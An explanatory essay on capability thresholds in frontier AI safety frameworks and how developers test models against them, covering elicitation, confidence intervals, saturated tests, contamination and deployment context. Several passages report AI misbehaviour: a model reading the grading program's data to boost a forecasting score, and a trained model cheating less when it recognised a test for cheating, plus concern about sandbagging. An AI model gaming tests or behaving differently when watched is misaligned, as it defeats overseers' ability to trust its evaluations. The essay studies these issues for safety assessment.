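# Capability thresholds in frontier AI safety frameworks, and whether test results can represent how a model is deployed and used

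## What are frontier safety frameworks, and what does a capability threshold do?

Frontier safety frameworks are policies in which AI developers set out how they identify, test for and limit catastrophic risks from their most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have one, as do at least nine other companies. The frameworks address a few dangers, namely that a model might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, carry out serious cyberattacks, or automate AI research so quickly that people can no longer oversee it. They mostly don't cover ordinary failings, such as wrong or offensive answers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the bar at "severe harm", defined as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

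In most frameworks, the developer promises that if a model can do X, safeguards Y will be in place before step Z. X is a capability threshold, a described level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or further analysis. Safeguards can be anything that limits harm from the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, separate programs (classifiers) that screen its inputs and outputs, identity checks on customers, monitoring, or security for the model's files. Step Z is usually public release, but it can also be internal use or further training.

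The conditional form suits a field in which people disagree about when dangerous capabilities will arrive. A developer that expects them next year can make the same promise as one that expects them in ten years, and neither has to put heavy protections around a model that cannot do much. For some years, the case for safety rested mainly on models' limited capabilities. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that the limitations of its own models had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracks. A capability threshold marks the point beyond which the case for safety has to rest on something other than the model's limitations.

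### One threshold from end to end

OpenAI's cybersecurity category has all the usual parts, starting with a threat. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if it can be measured and could plausibly lead to severe harm. The harm must be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or not feasible to remedy. In cybersecurity, the lower-level worry is the volume of attacks. Attacks take skilled labour, and a model that supplied it could tip the balance between attackers and defenders even if it invented nothing. OpenAI also worries that a model able to act alone for long stretches and evade the company's monitoring would weaken OpenAI's ability to track every other risk.

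OpenAI then describes the capability at two levels. A model reaches the High level if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", meaning systems whose owners have made some effort to protect them, or by automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

A model is Critical if, with tools, it can find and develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" across many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. A zero-day exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw the software's makers do not yet know about. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. Roughly, a High model could greatly increase known kinds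 of harm, while a Critical model could cause a kind of harm without ready precedent.

These definitions contain no numbers, and words such as "reasonably", "relevant" and "many" are open to interpretation, so deciding whether a model has reached a threshold requires judgement. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews a report on the model's test results along with any other evidence and concludes whether the model has reached the threshold.

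What OpenAI then owes depends on the level, and each duty falls due at a different step. For a High model in cybersecurity the company requires:

- security controls as it develops the model;
- safeguards against misuse before it offers the model to outsiders;
- safeguards against misalignment, that is, against the model itself acting in harmful ways nobody intended, before large-scale use inside the company.

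Cybersecurity is the only one of OpenAI's three categories in which the High level triggers that last requirement. At the Critical level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The safeguards then apply during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

OpenAI can meet these duties in more than one way. To address misuse, it may argue that users cannot get dangerous help out of the model, that monitors will catch them before the harm grows too large, or that only trustworthy people have access. To address misalignment, it may argue, among other things, that the model lacks the permissions and connections it would need to do damage. OpenAI's list of safeguards is illustrative, and it warns that many of the techniques need further research.

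Last, someone must decide whether the model is safe enough to sell. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive has a deciding voice. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the equivalent decision and must then share it with the board.

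One critical commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, says the 2025 version has a more sensible structure than the old one, but objects that the sections on safeguards specify no level of assurance, so the framework is not much of a commitment. The objection is fair, judging by the text. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but doesn't quantify "sufficiently". An outsider can check whether OpenAI wrote the reports it promised, but it is much harder to check whether the safeguards were enough, because the same small group of people interprets the standard and applies it.

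### From one policy to twelve

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Anthropic published the first on 19 September of that year. OpenAI released an early version of its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That month, at a government summit on AI in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish such protocols. Four more companies joined later.

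*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) compares the policies that twelve companies had published by December 2025. All twelve describe safeguards for deployment, some form of oversight, and a way of updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the learned parameters someone would need to run a stolen copy of the model. Nine contain capability thresholds. The other three, from Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA, describe safeguards but have no thresholds in METR's sense. Nine policies include conditions for halting a deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development.

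Developers also use different kinds of thresholds. xAI and Magic rely heavily on scores from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored the same way for every model. Microsoft prefers qualitative descriptions, arguing that they are more flexible while the science of risk assessment is young. Outsiders can check a numerical threshold more easily, but its usefulness depends on how closely the score tracks the danger.

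The companies keep revising these policies. Anthropic lists nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, and thirteen months later the company still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presented the third version of Google DeepMind's policy, and the company added a lower tier of thresholds to it in April 2026. The table compares the three policies.

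| | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name for the thresholds | High and Critical capability thresholds | Capability or usage thresholds | Critical Capability Levels, with lower Tracked Capability Levels in some domains |
| Domains | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical and biological weapons, known and novel; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine learning research; misalignment |
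| What crossing one triggers | High: safeguards before deployment. Critical: safeguards during development too | The protections Anthropic plans for that threshold, and an account of the remaining risk in a public Risk Report | At a Critical level, a review of the safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context) before external launch; for advanced machine learning research levels, large-scale internal use as well |

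The three companies do not all set thresholds for the same risks. Anthropic's 2026 table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks, while OpenAI devotes one of its three categories to them. Only Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation, meaning a model that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework in 2025, reasoning that it does not fit the definition of severe harm.

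Even where the domains match, the thresholds may be set at different levels. For biological weapons, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all ask in effect about uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have. OpenAI's High level concerns uplift to "novices" with a basic technical background who want to create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021. Anthropic asks whether the model significantly helps people with something like an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain a weapon with catastrophic potential, and also to use it. Google DeepMind, in the wording that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reproduces, asks whether uplift to people with low to medium resources would add to the expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Two companies could therefore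 reach opposite findings about the same model and both be right by their own definitions.

### Red lines, risks and deployed systems

Developers expect their models to cross most capability thresholds sooner or later, and crossing one brings new duties. It does not mean the company has broken a rule, as it would with a red line, which is a limit that is not to be crossed at all. OpenAI's promise to halt development at Critical comes closest to a red line, but the halt lasts only until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In September 2026 OpenAI concluded, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that GPT-6 Astra was Critical in cybersecurity but that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Two days later it released the model with a *Safety overview* (2026).

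The requirements attached to a threshold can also change. OpenAI allows itself to lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

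Capability is also different from risk. Capability is what a model can do, or can help someone do, while risk is how likely harm is and how bad it would be. For example, two models that are equally good at finding software flaws pose different risks if one developer sells access to a few hundred vetted security firms and monitors their use, while the other releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

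OpenAI's first framework blurred this distinction. The company tested a model, added safeguards, and then ran the same capability tests on the safeguarded version. In 2025 OpenAI called that approach flawed and dropped it. A model that has learned to refuse will score badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, but the low score is weak evidence of how well the refusals would hold against a determined person. The company now writes a Capabilities Report on what the model can do and a separate Safeguards Report on how harm could come about in a particular deployment, how well each protection works, and how much risk is left. Google DeepMind's biological threshold, by contrast, partly includes risk because it refers to expected harm.

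The distinction between a model and a deployed system causes the most trouble. A model on its own turns inputs into outputs. People encounter it in a deployment context, which consists of the tools and permissions it has, the users who can access it, the safeguards around it and the environment in which it runs. The model and this context together make up the deployed system. The same model might answer questions in a chat window in one deployment and work overnight with a web browser, a company's passwords and a dozen copies of itself in another.

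The frameworks take some account of how models are deployed and used. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity concerns a model with tools, and its Critical level for biology includes a model that someone could connect to laboratory equipment. A significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as releasing its weights or letting customers train it further, can require the company to reassess it. Anthropic goes further with one of its 2026 thresholds, which applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Under that wording, the same model could meet the threshold in one organisation but not in another. In August 2026, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* to revise its framework to better reflect the environments in which models operate.

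Most thresholds describe a model, and developers judge whether a model has reached one largely from tests they run before release. But the release decision concerns a deployed system, whose tools, users and safeguards may differ from those in the tests and may change again after release. Developers and their critics disagree about how well the test results represent the deployed system.

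## How does a developer test whether a model has reached a threshold?

Developers have to test indirectly for most of the abilities their frameworks name. They can't ask a model to help build a real weapon, and they would learn whether it doubles the pace of AI research only after months of using it. So they describe how harm might come about and identify the ability that would make the difference. They then find safer tasks that require the same skills, get the model to do as well on them as it can, and compare its scores with an alert level they set beforehand. Experts weigh the scores along with whatever else the company knows, and someone decides whether the model has reached the threshold.

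### From a threat to a score

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) contains the first of these steps for known biological weapons. The company worries about individuals or small groups with limited means. It assumes that someone without expertise would need detailed guidance for weeks or months, over dozens of exchanges with the model. It ranks pathogens that could start a pandemic above chemical weapons, because an attacker would need many chemical attacks to do comparable damage, and others could detect the campaign along the way.

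This description of the threat determines which ability the developer tests for. A model adds a great deal if it can guide a novice through a long project in which many steps are likely to fail, but it adds little beyond a search engine if it can only recite one dangerous fact.

Nobody can measure that dangerous ability directly, so developers use proxy tests that stand in for it. Anthropic admits that it is hard to infer real danger from proxy scores. It doesn't know how skilled an attacker would be, and experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge (the hands-on skill that turns theory into practice) matters. The test tasks are also only representative of the skills involved.

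Testers then try to bring out the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. They want a high estimate because an attacker might have months to find an approach that the testers missed in a week. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview describes the company's elicitation for its biology tests. Anthropic used a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, gave it tools and let it reason at length. It also studied the model's failures and rewrote the prompts to address them. It tested several versions saved during training and reported the highest score on each test.

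Weak elicitation can make a test greatly understate a model's capabilities. In one of Anthropic's tests of AI research skill, a model has to make a piece of low-level code run faster. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the company's standard scaffold (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through many steps) and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. Anthropic treats 200-fold as equivalent to eight hours of human work and 300-fold as equivalent to forty, so changing the scaffold moved the model from below the lower mark to above the higher one.

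The developer then compares the score with an alert score, which is set below the score it would expect from a dangerous model. If the model scores clearly below the alert score, the developer rules it out, meaning the results show that it is clearly below the threshold. If the model reaches the alert score, the developer examines it more closely.

A low score on a cheap automated test is more informative than a high one, because the test usually covers only one part of the dangerous ability. A model would struggle to guide someone through a virology project if it couldn't answer virology questions, but it may answer them well and still be useless as a guide.

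Suppose, for illustration, that a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has crossed a threshold. The developer then gives it a test that a model would pass 95% of the time if it had crossed the threshold and 50% of the time if it had not. If the model fails, the chance that it has crossed falls to about 2%, but if it passes, the chance rises only to 32%. To learn more from a pass, the developer needs a test that models below the threshold fail, which generally means a longer, more realistic and more expensive test, often with human participants.

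The last steps therefore depend on judgement. At Anthropic, specialists write up the evidence, colleagues comment on it, and the Responsible Scaling Officer decides whether the model has reached the threshold.

### An example with 50 tasks

Imagine a developer that has 50 tasks and an alert score of 60%. Its model solves 27 of them, or 54%, which is below the alert. But 50 tasks are a small sample, and with a different 50 of the same kind the model might have done better or worse. The usual approximation for the 95% interval around a score is

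p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of tasks solved and n the number of tasks. With p = 0.54 and n = 50, the interval runs from about 40% to 68%. The alert score lies inside it, so the developer cannot rule the model out.

A score of 23 out of 50 would have been just low enough, because the top of its interval falls slightly below 60%. With a score of 54%, the developer would need about 270 tasks to narrow the interval enough to exclude the 60% alert level. That many tasks would be hard to produce, because each represents a day or a week of expert work, and someone has to write it and check the answers.

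Suppose the developer's specialists believe that a dangerous model would solve at least 75% of these tasks, but they set the alert at 60%. They want a safety margin because they suspect that their first attempt will not bring out everything the model can do. If they had set the alert at 75%, the developer would have cleared the model, since the whole interval lies below that.

Now suppose the developer reviews the 23 failures and finds that in several of them the model ran out of room for its notes. They fix the problem and run the tasks again, and the model solves 33, or 66%. The new interval runs from about 53% to 79%, so the model is now over the alert level and the developer can no longer rule out even the 75% level. The model itself hasn't changed, and without the margin the company would have released it based on the first result. The developer can no longer use this test to show that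 the model isn't dangerous, though the new result doesn't prove that it is.

The interval also leaves out the larger uncertainty, which is how closely the tasks resemble what an attacker would face. Adding more tasks of the same kind would not reduce that uncertainty. The interval accounts only for chance in which tasks the developer chose, and it assumes that the tasks are independent of one another.

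### The biology tests of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic published its results for Mythos Preview in April 2026. It had decided to offer the model only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work, but assessed the biological risks as though it might release the model to everyone. Its CB-1 threshold covers known chemical and biological weapons. Its CB-2 threshold covers helping groups with greater means, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, make novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

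The company ran four automated tests for CB-1 and one for CB-2.

| Test | Threshold | Alert score | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First long virology task | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Second long virology task | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Virology questions with images | CB-1 | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.483 | 0.574 |
| Getting past the screening used by companies that make DNA to order | CB-1 | Success for all ten pathogens against one screening method (low concern); for one pathogen against all methods (high concern) | Could not reliably meet all of the test's requirements together | The same, with a weaker performance |
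| Predicting what RNA sequences do, and designing new ones | CB-2 | Average above the 75th percentile of human participants; then above the best of them | Somewhat lower than Mythos Preview on average | Above the first level, below the second |

These scores are of limited use for ruling out dangerous capabilities. On the first virology task, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview scored only 0.02 apart but fell on opposite sides of the alert. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had scored 0.89 on the same task in the best of its five attempts. The questions with images are even less useful. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.397 on them, well above the human experts, yet Anthropic still considers that model weak enough to need only its lighter protections. In February the company included the figure only to show the trend.

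The RNA test is more demanding. Anthropic ran it with Dyno Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to engineer gene therapies and had already given the same exercise to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. Participants use a small set of measurements to work out how a sequence relates to its function, then predict the function of other sequences and design better ones. The people had two to three hours, while each model made eight attempts with a two-hour limit on its use of tools. Mythos Preview beat the 90th percentile of the human participants at prediction, but its average did not exceed the best human score on either part. Anthropic called the test an early indicator that is necessary but not sufficient for showing that a model can design novel biological sequences.

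The model went past the first alert in most of the automated tests, so Anthropic had to reach its verdicts by other means. More than a dozen experts probed the model and graded its help from 0 to 4, where 2 meant specific information that would save an expert meaningful time and 4 meant rare insights that few experts in the world could offer. Anthropic had decided that a median of 2 would be a meaningful sign of CB-1 ability, and that CB-2 would require a 4 from at least a third of the experts, and from no fewer than three. The median was 2. Two biology experts gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4. The experts found that the model summarised published work quickly and broadly, but was overconfident, tended to over-engineer, and was poor at telling good ideas from implausible ones. Trials in which biologists worked with the model also gave evidence against CB-2 ability.

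Anthropic wrote that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes the CB-1 threshold, and applied the safeguards for that threshold anyway. It concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, citing weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning and strategic judgement. It conceded that, on a very literal reading of its policy, the model already gave the relevant groups "significant help" by making them more productive, as many other models do. The company said this was not the risk it had in mind and that it would probably revise the wording.

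It did so in August. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a critical commentary, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the new threshold covers only a model's ability to replace scarce human expertise, and worries that it now excludes other kinds of help. He also expects developers to change a threshold if a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Anthropic's clarification may well be closer to what the company always meant. But a promise made in advance is less useful if the company decides what it means after seeing the results.

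In June, Anthropic again judged that a new model, Claude Mythos 5, did not cross CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic believed that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

### The "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic had already described the general problem in February 2026, when it explained why it was rewriting its policy. It had expected to know clearly when a model reached a threshold. It would then strengthen its own safeguards and use the evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act too. Instead, it was in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to support a strong argument that the risk was high.

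Anthropic supported an extensive trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies are also slow enough that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The company says the science of evaluation can't yet give decisive answers.

This changes what the tests are for. Since releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic has required its stronger safeguards for any model of similar or greater general ability, and it uses automated scores mainly to compare new models with that level. It reserves the expensive trials for models behind the frontier, where a low result could still justify weaker safeguards. The third version of its policy also puts less weight on whether a test can show that a model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, and more on an overall assessment of risk, though the company must still address whether the model has crossed it.

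### Saturation

A test is saturated when models do so well on it that it no longer separates them from one another, or a safe model from a dangerous one. In the invented example with a 20% starting chance that the model is dangerous, a harmless model passed half the time. Once harmless models pass 95% of the time, as dangerous ones do, a pass leaves that chance at 20%.

The problem is most advanced in tests of AI research ability. A model would reach Anthropic's threshold for this ability if it could replace the company's whole research staff at competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. For years Anthropic gave its models a set of research tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them could not be close to the threshold. Mythos Preview cleared the marks equivalent to four and eight hours of human work on every task, and the forty-hour mark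 on two of the three tasks that had one. Anthropic concluded that the tasks no longer provided evidence that a model was short of the threshold, and did not use them to decide whether Mythos Preview had reached it.

It turned to other evidence, all of it softer:

- A survey of 18 staff asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it already could, and four gave it even odds of doing so after three more months of work on its scaffold.
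- An index combining many benchmarks showed Anthropic's models improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where one puts the bend in the line. Anthropic attributed the jump to human research after interviewing the people involved, and acknowledged that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public.
- The Responsible Scaling Officer judged, from watching the company's daily work, that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, especially the senior ones.

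I would be a mistake to dismiss this evidence.

People who use a model every day notice failings that short, well-defined tasks miss. Anthropic published several examples, including one in which the model reran identical code to try to get a better measurement by chance. But outsiders can't check such impressions, and the staff have an interest in the result. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which concerns the previous model, agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate. Most of the tests were saturated, so the case relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, one of whom never directly answered a key question.

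Outside testers have had the same difficulty. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said it would need more hard tasks to establish a limit by testing alone. In September, METR (2026) ran only a few tests of its own on the next version. It relied primarily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire and an interview, along with background from METR's earlier work.

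By August, Anthropic was reporting that its most concrete task-based tests of research ability had begun to saturate. According to Benzinga (2026), the company still did not believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research, but it was less confident of this than before.

Developers can write harder tests. Anthropic's August report introduced CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the root cause of problems that the company's staff had already solved. It excludes problems that Mythos Preview could reliably diagnose. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Mowshowitz reports that Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. All three scores are below 85%, but a model may reach that level soon.

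### Contamination and evaluation awareness

Contamination occurs when a test's questions or answers are in a model's training data. Developers train on text from the web, where many benchmarks and discussions of them are public, so a model may reproduce an answer from its training data that it could not have worked out. The remedy is to keep tests private. Dyno had never published its RNA sequences, and an outside group tested Mythos Preview on an unpublished machine learning problem. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two.

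A model can also find the answers during the test. In a forecasting task, Mythos Preview found the data that the grading program used and trained its forecasting model on that data. Anthropic excluded the affected runs and had people check the top scores.

Both problems raise scores. For a developer trying to show that a model has not reached a threshold, this is the safer error, because the likely result is a false alarm. But it also makes tests saturate sooner, and a trend built from contaminated scores may show progress that did not happen.

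Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, can instead make the model look safer than it is. In a test of dangerous ability, the model might hold back, so that its score understates what it can do. In a test of conduct, it might behave better than it would elsewhere.

In an experiment on conduct from Anthropic's August report, which Mowshowitz quotes, researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores by whatever means. It then cheated more often on a coding test than before. When the researchers presented the same set-up as a test for cheating, it cheated significantly less, and it often wrote in its reasoning that the evaluation called for honest behaviour. The change of presentation made no significant difference to the model without the extra training. Because the researchers trained this model to misbehave and told it about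 the test, the experiment is evidence that a model can adjust its conduct to a test, but not that released models commonly do.

The harder case is a model that recognises a test without saying so. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic looked for signs of such awareness in the model's internal activity and studied what happened when those signs were suppressed. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) still lists as a limitation of its argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Anthropic holds that this only partly undermines its tests of whether models have harmful aims. Mowshowitz replies that the tests would be least reliable in the case that matters, because a model with dangerous aims would have the most reason to behave well when it recognised a test.

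### Treating an uncertain model as if it had crossed

Developers can deal with much of this by not requiring proof that a model has reached a threshold. If a company can't rule out that it has, the company can apply the safeguards the threshold calls for and proceed. Applying unnecessary safeguards is the less serious error, because it costs money and annoys some legitimate users, while leaving out necessary ones could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic took this approach in May 2025, when it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for stronger protections on Claude Opus 4, and found that it could put them in place at reasonable cost.

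The approach works less well where safeguards are expensive or don't yet exist. Anthropic has said that some of the protections its earlier policy envisaged for more capable models might be impossible without help from governments and other companies, and its own uncertainty makes them harder to persuade. Anthropic also hasn't treated every doubtful case as a crossing. In April it concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

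Once precautionary safeguards are in place, Anthropic may analyse in less detail whether the model has crossed the threshold, since less depends on the answer, but it becomes more important to show that the safeguards work. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and retroactively raised its estimate of the risk posed by known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low".

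In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the AI research threshold, which serves as an early warning. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, as *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on anything it had observed in current ones.

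## Why might a test score not show the risk of a deployed model?

Suppose a developer overcame all these difficulties and could measure exactly what its model is able to do. It still would not know how much harm would follow from releasing the model, because that also depends on the deployment context and on how well potential victims can defend themselves. Critics of capability testing have built an argument on this fact:

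1. The harm a model does depends on its deployment context as well as on its abilities.
2. Tests before release measure the model in one context, which the testers set up.
3. The contexts in which people later use the model differ from the testers' context, and from one another, by enough to change the risk greatly.
4. So the same test score is compatible with very different risks, and a developer cannot read the risk of a deployed system from the score alone.

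This conclusion doesn't by itself show that developers should abandon capability thresholds, since a critic would also need to show at least that something better is available.

### Where the argument comes from

In safety engineering, industries that handled hazardous materials used to assess each component of a process separately and add up the results to judge the whole. This works badly where people and software interact with a lot of freedom, because the interactions can create dangers of their own. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) argued that AI testing, like safety engineering, needed to move from assessing components to assessing whole systems. They all worked at Google DeepMind, so the argument had early support inside a leading developer.

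Weidinger and colleagues called capability evaluation "critical, but insufficient" and proposed evaluating AI at three layers: what the system can do, how people interact with it, and how it affects society. For misinformation, a capability test can measure how often a model produces false statements. Whether anyone believes them depends on who is reading and whether the product labels its output as synthetic. The effect on public knowledge depends partly on whether there are institutions that check facts.

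The best-known version of this argument is *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. Its main example is a phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which is not shown to the model that writes the email. A developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), also by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues more generally that an attack may consist of many harmless steps, and that only the attacker's own software contains the information about how they fit together.

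The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, acknowledges in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that capability thresholds alone "may miss important contextual factors" about how people could use a system after release. Outside the industry, *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts frontier AI with self-driving cars, which engineers assess for particular road layouts and speed limits. Versions of this argument from 2026 put more weight on agents, which use tools as well as answer questions. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), for example, treats an agent's safety as a property of a model working through a particular scaffold in a particular environment.

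### How well the premises hold up

Hardly anyone disputes that harm depends on context, though Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. The disagreement is mostly about what to do. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or deployment, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either entirely. This seems right, and it is compatible with nearly everything in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay except its title.

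Some of the essay's examples have also become dated. In 2024 it could say that the biological information models gave out was readily available on the internet, and that the hard parts were obtaining materials and doing the laboratory work. The 2026 thresholds address those hard parts, since they depend on whether a model can guide someone through a long project. The essay also judged that open-weight models that find software flaws added little risk. OpenAI has since judged a model Critical in cybersecurity, so at the least, that estimate needs to be redone for each generation of models.

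The claim that tests measure a model in a single context applies more to public benchmarks than to developers' own tests. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) criticises evaluators for testing models through only one access route, typically one that most users never use, even though the route and the availability of web search both change the output. Frontier developers already do more than this when they elicit a model's abilities and assess its safeguards.

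Outsiders often can't tell what a developer has assessed. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), many industry thresholds do not specify whether they concern a model's raw capability or its capability in a particular setting, including whether the user is a novice or an expert. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a similar problem with a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that a model was incapable of scheming, meaning covertly working against its developers. External reviewers found it unclear whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its scaffold, memory, tools and guardrails. The safety case also covered "internal deployment" without detailing which teams would use the model or what for. These are problems of documentation more than of testing, and they are easier to fix.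 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that evaluation reports record the system's version, its environment and how the testers elicited its abilities.

The remaining claim is that contexts differ enough to matter. Experiments with different tools and with human users provide direct evidence on this, and simple arithmetic shows how much the differences could matter.

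### Three deployments of one model

For misuse, a rough formula is

extra successful harms per year = A × s × d

where A is the number of attempts per year by people with access to the model, s is the share of those attempts that get past the safeguards, and d is how much the model raises an attempt's chance of success. If an attacker would succeed 1% of the time without the model and 3% of the time with it, d is 0.02.

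Suppose a developer is deciding how to release a model for which d is 0.02. All the numbers here are invented.

| Deployment | A | s | d | Extra harms per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted customers only, with no restrictions on what they ask | 0.1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Open to everyone, with safeguards | 50 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Open to everyone, with the safeguards missing | 50 | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |

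If only vetted customers could use the model, the developer would expect one extra harm every 500 years. With open access, it would expect one every 20 years if the safeguards work and one every year if they are missing. The model and its test score are the same in all three cases, but the risk varies by a factor of 500.

In the same example, if the developer believed that its safeguards stopped 95% of attempts but they really stopped 80%, open access would cause 0.2 extra harms a year instead of 0.05, and no test of the model's abilities would reveal the error.

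A capability test is most informative about d, but even d depends partly on things outside the model, including the skill of the person making the attempt and what else that person could use. A model adds less if a comparable one is already available. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. In April 2026, the institute found that a second developer's model scored 71.4% on expert-level cyber tasks, against 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview. Once people could use one of these models, the other would presumably have added less, even though its score stayed the same.

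However, if developers count only the risk each model adds, small additions across a series of models can become a large total. The Frontier Model Forum warns of this "risk creep" in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025).

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI calculate risk from the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success at each stage of the attack, and the damage a successful attack causes. Experts estimate each quantity as a range, and a simulation combines the ranges.

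A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk in seven of them. None of the four factors accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios. The results are tentative because they rest largely on estimates, not records of attacks, but they suggest a weakness in the simple formula. A model that makes attacks cheaper may also lead more people to attempt them, so A can rise along with d.

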